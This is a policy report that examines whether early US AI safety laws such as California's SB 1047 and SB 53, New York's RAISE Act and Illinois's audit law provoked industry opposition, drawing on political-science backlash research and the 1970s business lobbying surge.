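# Political backlash as a cost of early AI safety policy wins

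## The early rules and the opposition that followed

AI safety policy is the part of technology regulation that deals with severe harm from the most capable AI systems. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the official announcement of the state's safety law, listed automated crime and help with making bioweapons as risks. It also cited an international expert report that warned of AI-enabled hacking and of society losing control over AI systems. Rules about biased hiring software, deepfakes or children's chatbots belong to AI law more broadly. Most safety rules apply to frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable models, and most require them to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report dangerous incidents promptly and protect employees who raise alarms.

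American governments began adopting AI safety rules in late 2023. Opposition grew at the same time, through campaigns against individual bills, political funds with more than $100 million behind them, and repeated attempts in Washington to override state laws. President Biden's 2023 executive order has been revoked, but the state laws on frontier developers were still standing at the start of December 2026. People who want safety rules disagree about how much the opposition set them back and whether moving early provoked it.

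A fairly small set of organizations pushes for these rules. Nonprofits do much of the drafting and lobbying. Encode (formerly Encode Justice) co-sponsored California's first big safety bill, and Secure AI helped shape the Illinois law of 2026. Philanthropic funders pay for much of the research and advocacy, most prominently Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Many people at these organizations have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and opponents of safety rules often raise the connection as an accusation.

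Some companies are on the same side, at least part of the time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave $20 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The nonprofit has ties to three super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate spending with them. OpenAI joined Anthropic in supporting the Illinois law, as Dougherty reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), but its president, Greg Brockman, is a key funder of the main super PAC network on the other side, as Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported.

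### The rules in order

An AI safety policy win, as the term is used from here on, is a law, executive order, public institution or binding commitment meant to reduce severe harm from advanced AI. These are the main American wins, plus the best-known near-miss:

- October 30, 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which requires developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump later repeals it, a change that Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) counts among the tech sector's gains.
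- September 29, 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047, which the legislature had passed as a bipartisan bill, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, as the California Governor's Office announced in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).
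- December 19, 2025: New York's Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act, which adds a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and a state office to enforce the law.
- July 6, 2026: Illinois's Governor JB Pritzker signs SB 315, the first state law to require annual outside audits. The audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, a year after the law itself takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).
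- September 9, 2026: Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405, which set rules for AI auditors but, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out, do not oblige any developer to get an audit.

Britain and the United States also set up AI safety institutes in 2023 to test advanced models, and both governments renamed theirs in 2025. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is a much broader law that sorts AI systems into risk categories.

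The state laws affect more of the country than their number suggests. California, New York and Illinois have about a fifth of the US population, but lawmakers quoted by Dougherty say the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market. A developer that complies there has little reason to behave differently in the other 47 states. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that advises companies on such rules, calls the result a de facto national standard. Companies that dislike the standard have good reason to seek preemption, federal action that overrides state law on the same subject.

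### The opposition

SB 1047 drew the first large opposition campaign. The bill's opponents told Fortune (2024) that its language was vague, that developers would fear liability for whatever customers did with their models, and that it would entrench a few rich companies while China pulled ahead. Academics and open-source developers made these arguments, as did large firms. Much of the campaign's intensity came from accelerationists, who believe that people should build AI as fast as possible and that safety regulation does harm.

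In 2025 the fight moved to Washington. Congress considered a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to strip it from a budget bill. On December 11 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and cutting off states with "onerous" ones from part of a federal broadband fund. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later anyway. The White House released a framework in March 2026. In July a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed. It would have barred states from placing new obligations on AI developers in three areas, including audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), which sets out this sequence, calls the industry's recent record a run of setbacks. One came on November 19, when the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author announced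 a rewrite that would let stricter state laws survive.

In August 2025, between the Senate vote and Trump's order, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a super PAC network with more than $100 million. Meta also announced a separate fund for California, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. SB 1047 had failed almost a year earlier, and Newsom had not yet signed SB 53. The biggest single piece of organized opposition therefore came after the first failed attempt at a strict law and before any of the state laws listed above existed, so if its donors were reacting to safety rules at all, they were reacting to the prospect of them.

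### Two things called backlash

Patashnik (2022), in *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, defines policy backlash as widely noticed resistance produced by a change, or an attempted change, in policy. Here, backlash means widely noticed resistance to AI safety rules, adopted or attempted, whatever its cause. This definition includes attempted rules because SB 1047 never became law, and it leaves the cause open because people dispute whether the safety push produced the resistance.

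Counter-mobilization is the organized part of a backlash, in which opponents assemble money, staff, groups and campaigns to stop or undo a policy. Patashnik lists it alongside voter revolts and grassroots protest, and finds that most backlashes mix pressure from above and below. Resistance to AI safety rules is mostly organized, at least on the evidence from 2026, when voters showed little sign of wanting fewer rules.

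A reversal is the repeal, override, suspension or weakening of a rule after its adoption. Trump's repeal of the Biden order counts, but Newsom's veto of SB 1047 does not because the bill never became a rule, though a veto can set safety advocates back just as much. Colorado is an example of weakening. In May 2026 its governor signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act that, in the view of the privacy group EPIC, drops many safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The 2024 act was mainly about algorithmic discrimination, so it is a borderline case for this report. Backlash does not always lead to reversal. Patashnik notes that dismantling existing programs remains hard even in a polarized era, although the losers now have more reason to keep fighting.

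Journalists also use "backlash" for public worry about AI, which pushes toward regulation. In August 2024, Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* applied the word to the academics and companies fighting SB 1047. Nine months later, Brookings used it for public worry about AI and predicted that this worry would lead to regulation. The prediction has held up fairly well. By the November 2026 midterms, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to the exit poll cited in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. On the same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, as Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

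This second phenomenon is called "public backlash against AI" in this report. It overlaps with support for safety rules but is not the same. Someone angry about electricity bills or a nearby data center may have no view on bioweapons. *What Comes After SB 1047?*, an essay published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional right after SB 1047 was vetoed, anticipated this overlap. It noted that actors from the union SAG-AFTRA had backed the bill out of a general dislike of AI, though some dismissed the catastrophic risks it addressed, and it warned safety advocates against becoming another anti-technology cause. Public anger may have helped those advocates more than the warning allowed for, but it also makes the effect of their own efforts harder to isolate.

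### Three readings of the record

The safety push may have provoked the opposition. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, who worked on SB 1047, told Fortune that he had not expected such a massive counter-offensive, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the bill, admitted that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". Two years later, Leading the Future spent about $8 million to keep Alex Bores, a New York legislator, out of Congress after he had sponsored the RAISE Act. The campaign against Bores is stronger evidence than the surprise over SB 1047 because it ties a particular sum to a particular rule. Gandhi and Wiener could have been surprised by opposition that was already forming.

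Another explanation is that the opposition would have come anyway as the industry grew. Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, and hired two of its senior people to run the new network. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) traces the plan to crypto's success in the 2024 elections, which had nothing to do with AI safety. The industry was also worried about more than safety bills. In a November 2025 analysis, the trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced that year and 131 enacted. At that point, SB 53 was the only law from the list above that a governor had signed. An industry facing that many bills would probably have built a political fund without SB 1047. It could still have used the fund against Bores because of the RAISE Act, in which case safety advocates influenced the choice of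 target but not the size of the fund.

On the last reading, the safety push provoked opponents, and their reaction helped the safety side. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash to the attack "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Calvin has an interest in that account, and Bores lost. But Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) adds that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act. NDTV Profit reports that the race mobilized safety advocates and that Brockman, under pressure from OpenAI employees, withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. In November, ten of the 17 congressional candidates whom Public First backed won their seats, including Wiener.

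Those November results don't clearly show that the industry's money backfired, because a good year for Democrats and existing public hostility to data centers could account for much of what safety advocates gained. Democrats won nearly everywhere. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, and Stan notes that most Republicans backed by either AI camp lost. Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 were elected, many of them in safe seats.

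These interpretations can each be right about a different episode, since a president's repeal of his predecessor's order and an industry fund's attack on a state legislator may have different causes.

### A rule now or a rule later

Anyone deciding whether to push for a safety rule this year or wait needs some view on which of these readings is right. If the push provokes the opposition, a later or milder rule might avoid part of it. If the opposition is coming anyway, waiting avoids little of it, and legislators will later face the same opponents, better funded, with no law in place. If attacks tend to backfire, an early fight can leave supporters stronger, although it is risky to count on opponents overreaching. Much depends on the provoked share, the fraction of the opposition's damage that would not have occurred without the policy push.

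Waiting also has drawbacks. Even in his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to a proposed three-year bar on state rules, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Patashnik warns that fear of a backlash leads to timid policy, but that sponsors who ignore the risk can fail to pass their bill or to keep it in force.

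Another option is to pass a smaller rule now. Hyperdimensional, which thought Newsom was right to veto SB 1047, advised the bill's supporters to split it into pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency duties, and seek agreement on one. Some advocates also expect inoculation, meaning that a modest early rule would reduce later opposition by making regulation familiar and easy to live with. SB 53 was roughly that kind of rule, and the early evidence on inoculation is mixed. Trump signed his order against state AI laws less than three months after Newsom signed SB 53, yet the Illinois audit law, which goes further than SB 53, passed the state House unanimously the following year with OpenAI's support.

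## When new rules provoke organized opposition

Political scientists and economists have studied backlash in fields with longer records than AI policy, such as civil rights, health insurance and wind power. Their work is relevant to whether to pass a rule now or later, because it covers how rules provoke opposition and how opponents gain strength while legislators wait.

### Motive, means and an opening

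Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, has the most developed theory of policy backlash. In *Countermobilization* (2023), he argues that a policy triggers backlash when it imposes losses, overreaches, challenges arrangements to which people are strongly attached, benefits people whom others consider undeserving, or ignores what voters want. Losses that fall heavily on a few people give them an especially strong reason to fight.

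SoRelle (2025) explains in a review of the book that opponents need means and opportunities as well as a motive to mount a campaign. Means are the money, staff and members that keep a fight going for years. Opportunities usually come from allies in power, such as a friendly party or a sympathetic official at another level of government. The American system offers many opportunities, since opponents who lose in one place can "shop" for persuadable policymakers in another. AI companies unhappy with California's legislature, for example, can look for help in Congress or the White House.

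All three have to be present, so backlash isn't automatic. Patashnik's book describes policy changes that provoked little of it, including two that seem likely to anger the public: the government's rescue of failed savings and loan institutions and a change that let people convicted of drug felonies receive welfare.

SoRelle thinks Patashnik's definition of backlash is too broad. Theories of politics have long predicted that people who bear concentrated costs will become politically active, and she doubts that the word adds anything when an interest group fights a proposal that would cost it money. She suggests reserving it for resistance to a loss of status, as when conservatives in North Carolina campaigned against anti-discrimination protections for transgender people that cost the campaigners nothing directly. The wider definition is more practical for AI policy, since a super PAC can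 help kill a bill whether or not its donors feel a loss of status. But her distinction helps predict whether a milder rule would reduce opposition. A company that objects to the price of compliance may drop its opposition if the price falls, but an accelerationist who objects to regulation as such probably won't.

To see whether backlash has become more common, Patashnik coded 1,932 New York Times articles on domestic policy from 1960 to 2019 that used the word "backlash." The most articles came from 1964 (171) and 1966 (131), followed by 2017 (102), 2016 (98) and 2019 (67). The articles were largely about civil rights in the 1960s, and by the 2010s they also covered health care, trade and immigration. The vast majority described conservative reactions. Patashnik concludes that countermobilization was also heightened in the 2010s, which he attributes to partisan polarization, cultural change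 and the growth of government.

The count is, as he says, a rough indicator, because it measures how often one newspaper used a word, and words go in and out of fashion. One long fight can fill dozens of articles while a quiet, successful lobbying campaign fills none, which is a serious gap for studying industry opposition. The count also doesn't show how many policies governments adopted in each decade without trouble, so it can't be used to estimate the odds that a new rule will provoke a backlash. It does support the narrower claim that fights Americans once associated with civil rights now break out over almost any kind of policy.

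### Why small groups move first

Concentrated costs matter because of a problem that the economist Mancur Olson described in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group wins a political benefit, every member enjoys it, including those who did nothing. Each member therefore has a reason to leave the work to others, and in a large group nearly everyone does. *Drawing Lobbyists to Washington* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2005) summarizes Olson as saying that a small group will mobilize without outside inducements if the benefit is valuable enough to individual members and one of them could win it alone.

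Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five AI companies $100 million, and a campaign to defeat it costs $20 million. Any one of the companies would save money by paying for the whole campaign itself. Now suppose the rule is worth $50 to each of 20 million people. Together they would gain $1 billion, twice what the companies would lose, but nobody will spend much time or money defending $50.

*Regulating AI* (2025), by Steven Callander of Stanford's business school, draws a practical lesson from Olson, who thought the weight of the interest groups on each side predicts a political outcome better than opinion polls do. Two-thirds of midterm voters thought AI would do more harm than good, but by Olson's reasoning that protects safety rules less than it seems to. Safety advocates partly get around this problem because, like their opponents, they have a small group with a lot at stake. A few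 large philanthropic donors pay for work that millions of people who each benefit a little would never organize to fund.

### How one side's gain changes the other side's spending

Olson explains who organizes. In 1983 another economist, Gary Becker, modeled something Olson doesn't cover, which is how opponents respond when the other side wins something. His model is a contest between one pressure group that seeks a subsidy and another that pays the tax funding it. Each group spends money on political pressure until an extra dollar of spending brings back only a dollar. A safety rule resembles Becker's tax, with the AI companies as the taxpayers.

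A stripped-down version for regulation needs only a few symbols. Supporters push for a rule of strictness *x*. Opponents undo an amount *y* of it, so the rule that survives is *R* = *x* − *y*. Living under the rule costs the opponents *C*(*R*), and undoing *y* costs them *D*(*y*) in political spending. They pick the *y* that makes the total, *C*(*R*) + *D*(*y*), as small as possible. That happens where

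*C*′(*R*) = *D*′(*y*)

Here *C*′ is what one more step of strictness costs them, and *D*′ is what undoing one more step costs. They keep spending as long as undoing a step costs less than living with it.

When supporters push harder, the rule gets stricter (*x* goes up). The opponents' response depends mostly on *C*′, the harm each further increase in strictness does to them. If that harm grows as the rule gets stricter, they have more reason to spend on fighting it. If it stays constant, their spending doesn't change. The supporters' success could also change *D*′, the difficulty of undoing each further part of the rule. A popular law is harder to undo, so opponents would undo less of it.

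The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Undoing an amount *y* costs *y*²/2. Living under the rule costs 2*R* if every step costs the same, or *R*²/2 if each step costs more than the last. In the bottom row, the industry has become three times as strong politically, so undoing any given amount costs a third as much.

| Situation | Push (*x*) | Undone (*y*) | Rule left (*R*) | Opponents' spending |
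|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest push, either kind of cost | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Strict push, every step costs the same | 8 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Strict push, each step costs more | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Strict push, each step costs more, stronger industry | 8 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

Opponents spend no more against a push that is twice as strict if each step of strictness costs the same to comply with, but four times as much if each step costs more than the last. Whether AI safety rules provoke their own opposition therefore depends partly on how compliance costs rise with strictness, which few people in the debate discuss. The third row also shows that a stricter push can be worthwhile despite a backlash, because the surviving rule is still twice as strict as the modest one even though opponents spend four times as much.

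That conclusion is too optimistic, because this version leaves out some of the costs that worry safety advocates most. It assumes that opponents can only weaken the rule they oppose. In practice, a super PAC that donors build to fight one law can go on to fight others and punish legislators who had nothing to do with the first.

Waste plays a large role in Becker's analysis. Taxes and subsidies usually destroy some value, so the payers lose more than the recipients gain. The more value a policy destroys, the harder the payers fight it and the less the recipients lobby for it. By this reasoning, an AI rule that costs developers a lot and does little for safety is a bad choice politically as well as on its merits.

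Few researchers have tested whether groups respond to each other in this way. In *Do interest groups compete?*, Ando notes that others had assumed or ignored Becker's model, and she tests it with data on pressure over additions to the US endangered species list. Groups responded to their own costs and benefits, but the results did not support the hypothesis that pressure from one side raises or lowers pressure from the other. If the same were true of AI, a company's opposition would depend on what a rule costs it and very little on how hard safety advocates campaign. Endangered species policy is very different from frontier AI policy, and Ando's data were limited, so this is only a weak reason to doubt that advocacy itself provokes opposition.

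### The cost of waiting

Becker takes each group's political strength as given. Callander argues that a new industry's strength grows, so regulating it is a race. Policymakers need time to learn what a technology does, and they can learn much of this only by watching people use it. Meanwhile the industry gets richer and turns some of its market success into political power. By the time policymakers know which rule they want, they may no longer be able to pass it.

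Callander lists four sources of an industry's political power: the number of votes in the industry and its suppliers, public sympathy, money, and whether its votes are in places that matter under the electoral rules. He points to crypto, whose largest firms had enormous market valuations and which became the largest political contributor of the 2024 US election cycle. AI companies have a great deal of money but, judging by the 2026 exit poll, little public sympathy, so their political power may be growing more slowly than their revenue.

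The bottom row of the table shows how the race affects a strict rule. Once the industry is three times as strong, the strict push leaves a rule of 2, whereas the same push made earlier would have left a rule of 4. An early push half as hard would also have left a rule of 2. The opponents do more damage than before while spending less, 6 instead of 8, so campaign spending is a poor measure of the damage a backlash does.

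Callander offers no data to support his argument. Without an estimate of how fast industry power grows, it is hard to say whether a year's delay matters a lot or hardly at all. Because early policymakers don't yet know what to require, he proposes deciding early who will regulate, either by creating an agency or by giving clear authority to an existing one, and leaving the details for later, rather than simply imposing strict rules now. He asks how finance would look if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had existed before the industry's malpractice in the 2000s. He also proposes keeping the industry politically divided, for instance by separating the companies with the most money from those with many jobs and an appealing message. Rival firms would then lobby against each other and reveal what they know about the technology.

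He also warns that the first companies in a market can use their influence to get standards that suit them and hold back competitors. A leading developer may support a safety law because it cares about safety, wants one predictable rule, or hopes to burden rivals. Whatever the reason, an industry is easier to regulate when it is split.

### Evidence from voters

Legislators often talk about backlash as if it would come from voters. In *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2015) tested this idea for gay rights, where judges and commentators had repeatedly warned against moving too fast. They looked for a large, negative and enduring shift in opinion in response to an event that threatened the status quo.

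Researchers recruited 2,402 people online and randomly gave each a news story. One story reported that a court had legalized same-sex marriage in Oregon, another that the state legislature had done so, and another described a gay pride parade. A control group read about gun control. Respondents then reported their warmth toward gays and lesbians, their support for same-sex marriage, and how much the issue mattered to them. Because the stories were fictitious, the researchers also surveyed a new sample in June 2013, in the days after the Supreme Court issued two major rulings in favor of same-sex couples, and compared it with the earlier one.

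*Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash* (2016) reports no backlash in either test, even among evangelical Christians and people who strongly favor social hierarchy. The online sample did not represent the whole country, but the four researchers found the same thing in large surveys. The result is fairly convincing for mass opinion on this one issue, though they caution that elites or interest groups might still mobilize. In a later book, which its publisher presents under the headline *Grassroots America supports LBGTQ rights even when leaders do not*, they go further and conclude that anti-gay elites incited the opposition from the top down.

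This suggests that a strict AI safety law is unlikely to turn the public against safety rules by itself. But a super PAC such as Leading the Future can defeat a candidate without changing the public's mind about AI, because its advertisements can be about something else.

Voters react when a policy places a burden near them. Stokes (2015), in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, studied Ontario, where a Liberal government passed the Green Energy Act in 2009. The act offered developers long-term contracts for renewable power and removed local planning authority, so communities could not refuse wind turbines. Private developers chose the sites, mostly for the quality of the wind, so turbines were placed more or less independently of local politics. Stokes could therefore treat their placement as a natural experiment. She compared voting over time in precincts with and without turbines,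 and also used wind speed to predict where turbines would go.

In precincts with a proposed or working turbine, the Liberals' vote share fell by 4 to 10 percent compared with similar precincts, and the effect reached 3 kilometers from the turbines. Most of the drop came from people who switched their vote. The same voters did not punish the national Liberal Party, which had no say over the policy, so they seem to have known which government was responsible. Stokes reports in a 2015 summary for the LSE, *Governments who push popular climate policies can be punished*, that losses were bigger where turbines were already standing than where developers had only proposed them.

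The Liberals lost only about 6,050 votes in total because of the turbines, and 90 percent of people in a 2010 poll supported wind energy in their region. But over 50 anti-wind groups had mobilized, the party lost its majority by one seat in the 2011 election, and the press blamed rural anger at the policy. The government then placed a de facto moratorium on new turbines, so a minority with a strong local grievance stopped a widely supported policy.

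Urpelainen and Zhang (2016), in *Electoral Backlash or Positive Reinforcement?*, found nearly the opposite in the United States. Using wind potential in a similar way, they estimated that every 100 megawatts of wind capacity added between 2003 and 2012 raised the Democratic share of the House vote by roughly 2 percentage points, with estimates from 1.7 to 3. Incumbents as a group neither gained nor lost. They argue that Democrats gained because turbines bring jobs, business and income for landowners, and the people who benefit vote for the party that supports wind.

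Both studies can be right. Stokes studied precincts, where people live with the noise and the altered landscape, while Urpelainen and Zhang studied congressional districts, where more people share in the benefits. The comparison is loose because the two countries' parties differ. Still, AI safety rules mostly lack the kind of beneficiaries found in the American study, since almost nobody earns a living from a published safety framework. Mandatory audits may be an exception, because they would create a profession with a reason to defend them.

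### Evidence from lobbies

Most opposition to AI safety rules comes from organized groups, so research on lobbying is more relevant than research on voters. Leech and colleagues studied why lobbyists become active on some subjects and not others. They combined more than 45,000 lobbying reports from 1996 to 2000, covering 74 issue areas, with data on congressional hearings, which they could match to 56 of the areas. Each extra hearing in an area was associated with about one and a half more reports from organizations lobbying for themselves and three more from hired lobbyists. The area with the most hearings (119) would therefore be expected to have over 150 more reports from organizations lobbying for themselves, and over 300 more from hired lobbyists, than an area with the average number (12).

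Much of that comes from stable differences between subjects, since taxation always attracts lobbyists and unemployment insurance attracts hardly any. Controlling for how much lobbying an area already had reduced the effect of a hearing to a quarter of a report for organizations, which is only weakly significant, and to about two reports for hired lobbyists. *Congressional and Presidential Effects on the Demand for Lobbying* (Baumgartner, Larsen-Price and colleagues, 2011) repeated the analysis over 16 half-year periods. Twenty additional hearings were associated with about 36 more lobbying groups before that adjustment and fewer than four more after it.

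Even small additions, such as these four groups, can accumulate, because organizations that register to lobby on a subject are highly likely to stay. The 2011 paper also cites research in which congressional hearings led groups to mobilize in state capitals, so attention at one level of government can prompt lobbying at another.

These studies support the idea that government activity draws in organized interests, and they fit the surge of business lobbying that followed the federal regulations of the 1970s. They are weaker evidence that rules provoke opposition, because the reports cover supporters as well as opponents, and the researchers stress that government activity mobilizes both. A hearing is also much less than a law. Lobbyists may also persuade a committee to hold a hearing, although the 2005 study found a similar pattern using hearings from the previous ten years.

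The race Callander describes remains untested. The 2005 study's results could be read as evidence against him, because the number of firms in an industry made no significant difference once the study accounted for earlier lobbying. But the study had firm counts for only two years, and the number of firms barely changes in that time. A count of firms also wouldn't show a handful of AI companies becoming enormously valuable. The growth in AI lobbying could reflect the industry's new wealth as easily as the surge in state bills.

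Stokes's later research on American renewable energy laws looks at what opponents do after a law passes. Most states adopted renewable portfolio standards, which require electric utilities to get a rising share of their power from renewable sources by a set date. Legislators often had little idea what the standards would do, which Stokes calls the "fog of enactment", according to the Breakthrough Institute's review, *Peering Through "The Fog of Enactment"*. As states carried out the laws, utilities and other interest groups learned what was at stake, and utilities joined conservative political groups in organizing against the standards.

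In her dissertation, *Power politics*, Stokes compared six cases of change in renewable energy policy, drawing on more than 100 interviews with politicians, officials, utilities and interest groups. Ohio and Arizona weakened their policies, while Kansas and Colorado defeated attempts to weaken theirs. She found that such attempts are more likely to succeed when opponents are more numerous, more profitable or better connected, and that expansion is more likely when the law has built up a strong renewable industry. Six cases can't establish how often such laws fail, but they show that a law can look safe for years and then be weakened.

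Some states are still weakening their support for renewables. In July 2026 Legal Planet's *Renewable Energy Policy After the Federal Retreat* listed Idaho, Montana, Wyoming, Iowa, Missouri, Ohio and several others among them. The list covers more than portfolio standards, and the change in federal policy has made such moves easier.

Stokes's work is a reason for caution about inoculation. The easy passage of the Illinois audit law is weak evidence that earlier laws had calmed the opposition, because the audits don't start until 2028. If the fog of enactment applies to AI, the law won't be tested until companies receive their first audit bills and unfavorable reports.

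### When to expect a backlash

Patashnik's theory requires a motive, the means and an opening together, so a rule that lacks one of them should draw complaints but no lasting campaign. Opposition can also appear for reasons that have nothing to do with the rule. To tell whether a rule provoked it, the order of events is usually the best evidence, along with what the opponents' money went on. Backlash is likely when most of the following are true:

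1. A few organizations bear most of the cost, and the cost is large compared with the price of a campaign against the rule. This requires knowing who must comply and roughly what they would pay.
2. The rule demands much more than those organizations already do. Publishing a safety plan that a company has already written is cheap. New legal liability may not be, and costs that climb with each step are the ones that provoke extra spending.
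3. The rule threatens something that people outside the regulated companies care about, such as the freedom to release AI models openly. These opponents won't go away if compliance gets cheaper.
4. The opponents have money, staff and a working organization, or can quickly copy one from another industry. An organization that predates the rule is a sign that the rule did not create it.
5. Somebody in power is willing to block or override the rule. Partisan coding, the process by which a position comes to be seen as belonging to one political party, makes this more likely, because a single election can then put the rule's opponents in charge.
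6. Nobody has a concentrated stake in keeping the rule. Jobs, contracts or a new profession that depends on it would count as one.
7. The industry is united. If major companies support the rule, or want different versions of it, the opposition has less money and a weaker case.
8. The costs have started to bite. A law that has passed but does not yet require anything has not faced its hardest test, so an early calm counts for little.

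## Business and the US regulations of the 1970s

The best-known American example of rules provoking organized opposition comes from the 1970s. Within about a decade, Washington adopted a large body of consumer, environmental and workplace law, and business responded with a lobbying operation that was winning major fights by 1978. Noah (2021), a journalist who has written a history of American inequality, gives the common explanation that Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate who led many of the campaigns for these laws, was so influential that he "prompted an enormous counter-reaction by big business". Nader's influence was one cause, but companies were also reacting to inflation, falling profits and their unions. The main laws outlasted the reaction.

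### The laws

Congress tightened the safety standards for drugs in 1962, after the Washington Post reported on the sedative thalidomide. It began regulating car safety in 1966, a year after Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, his attack on the car industry. By the end of 1969 it had also passed laws on product labels, meat, gas pipelines, flammable fabrics, coal mines and what banks must tell their customers. President Nixon, a Republican, continued the trend in 1970 by creating the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and signing the Occupational Safety and Health Act. OSHA, which enforces the act, opened in April 1971.

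Business was out of practice at fighting regulation. *Liberalism at Work*, a scholarly history of OSHA, says employers defended their interests poorly while Congress debated the workplace safety law. According to *Power without Efficacy* (Mizruchi 2007), the leaders of the biggest companies had for most of the postwar period accepted unions, regulation and some welfare spending in return for a stable, profitable system.

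Business had not always been weak, though. Congress restricted unions in 1947 and again in 1959, both times to employers' satisfaction, according to *Shifting Coalitions*, Elinson's 2015 dissertation on business and the Republican Party. Some of what business gained after 1975 may therefore have been a return to normal after an unusually bad decade.

### Building a lobby

In August 1971 a corporate lawyer named Lewis Powell sent a confidential memo to a friend at the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's broadest business association. He urged business to defend itself in the universities, the media and the courts. Nixon nominated Powell to the Supreme Court two months later. The memo later became one of the best-known documents of the period.

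In 1972 the heads of the largest companies formed the Business Roundtable, the first new group since the 1940s to speak for several industries at once. The National Association of Manufacturers moved to Washington in 1975 and registered as a lobby for the first time. It also tried to merge with its old rival, the US Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber ran a "Stop OSHA" campaign in Congress and opened a litigation center in 1977. One longtime lobbyist, whom Noah quotes, told Business Week in 1979 that his job used to be "booze, broads, and golf" and was now organizing coalitions.

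Companies also set up groups to fight individual rules. *Liberalism at Work* describes how forty firms gave $1 million to found the American Industrial Hygiene Council to fight OSHA's proposed standard for carcinogens. More than 150 firms and trade associations eventually belonged to it. This is one of the period's clearest cases of provoked opposition, since nobody would have needed the council without the proposal.

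Popular accounts of the decade rely heavily on growth figures, which vary a lot in quality. The best are the Federal Election Commission's counts of the political action committees (PACs) that companies and unions registered (FEC 2002). A corporate PAC collects contributions, mostly from managers and shareholders, and passes them to candidates. Noah and Time's *The Swarming Lobbyists* each give a journalistic count of Washington offices.

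| Measure | Earlier | Later | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate PACs | 89 (end of 1974) | 1,206 (end of 1980) | Official count, but a change in the law accounts for part of the rise |
| Union PACs | 201 (end of 1974) | 297 (end of 1980) | Official count |
| Companies with Washington offices | About 100 (1968) | 500 or more (1978) | Noah and Time agree, but may share a source |
| Chamber of Commerce budget | Early 1970s | Three times as large by 1980 | Before inflation, so the real rise was about half |
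| Members of the National Federation of Independent Business | 300 (1970) | 600,000 (1979) | The first number cannot be right |

The small-business federation's reported growth from 300 members to 600,000 in nine years would have required more than 180 new members a day. The first figure was probably meant to be 300,000, in which case membership doubled. *Liberalism at Work* gives a more believable account, in which the federation was a paper organization through the 1960s and began lobbying aggressively after 1970.

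Consumer prices roughly doubled over the same years, so the Chamber's budget grew less in real terms than in nominal dollars. Its membership grew faster, roughly fourfold during the decade.

Companies were opening lobbying offices in Washington well before the EPA or OSHA existed. Noah puts the number of these offices at about a dozen in 1961, so it grew roughly eightfold in the seven years to 1968 and only fivefold in the next ten. The first drug and car-safety laws may explain some of this early growth, but not all of it.

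### What business won

The most surprising defeat was of a proposed consumer protection agency, which would have represented consumers before other agencies and in court but would not have written rules. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Consumer Protection Act* (1977), a paper on the bill's history, the Senate passed an early version 74 to 4, and in 1971 the House passed one 344 to 44 before a Senate filibuster stopped it. In 1975 the House passed the bill by only 208 to 199, and President Ford said he would veto it.

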